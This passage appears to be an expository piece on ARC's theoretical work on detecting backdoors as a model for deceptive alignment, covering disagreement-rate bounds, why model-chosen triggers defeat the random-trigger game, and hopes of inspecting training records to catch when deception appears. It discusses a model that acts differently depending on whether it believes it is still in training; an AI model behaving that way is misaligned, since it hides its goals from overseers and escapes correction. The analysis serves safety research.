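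ARC argues that the two models should rarely disagree on training inputs, because training would correct a model that often misbehaved there. If the training set grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ should be small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. A defender with unlimited computing time should then win the game.

That margin could be thin. Suppose $d$ equals the number of parameters, and developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, with each token counting as one input. One disagreement per training run then means $\varepsilon = 1/(20d)$, so the bound $15d\varepsilon$ on the probability of losing is 75%, which is worse than guessing. Disagreements would have to be 15 times rarer to bring the bound down to 5%.

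Christiano and colleagues point to a more basic flaw in the analogy. Their game restricts the attacker by drawing the trigger at random. A deceptive model's triggers instead depend on its architecture, the training distribution and, in ARC's account, the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training. The voting detector relearns the function, and relearning it in the same way might produce the same deception. ARC also worries that other methods of finding a more "normal" model could favour deception, because the planning behind it may be a general strategy of the kind those methods tend to select.

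Kaneko's lemma doesn't fill this gap because it needs training examples whose labels depend on the trigger rule, and deceptive alignment can arise without any. A developer could rerun the training and get another deceptive model, but would still have no labelled triggers to test it with.

Unlike the bank in the loan example, the developer has an honest record of the whole training process. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this record may be enough to detect the trigger even if the network's workings are as hard to read as an obfuscated program. In a talk in October 2024, Jacob Hilton of ARC recommended examining the training data, and the model during training, to see when the backdoor appears. Christiano and colleagues also hope for detectors that recognise the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training, since these wouldn't depend on a random trigger.

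This advice is based on the punctured-key attack, where the record contains a short key that the defender knows exactly how to use. An ordinary training record consists of a dataset and a long series of weights, and ARC doesn't identify anything in it that would serve as such a key.
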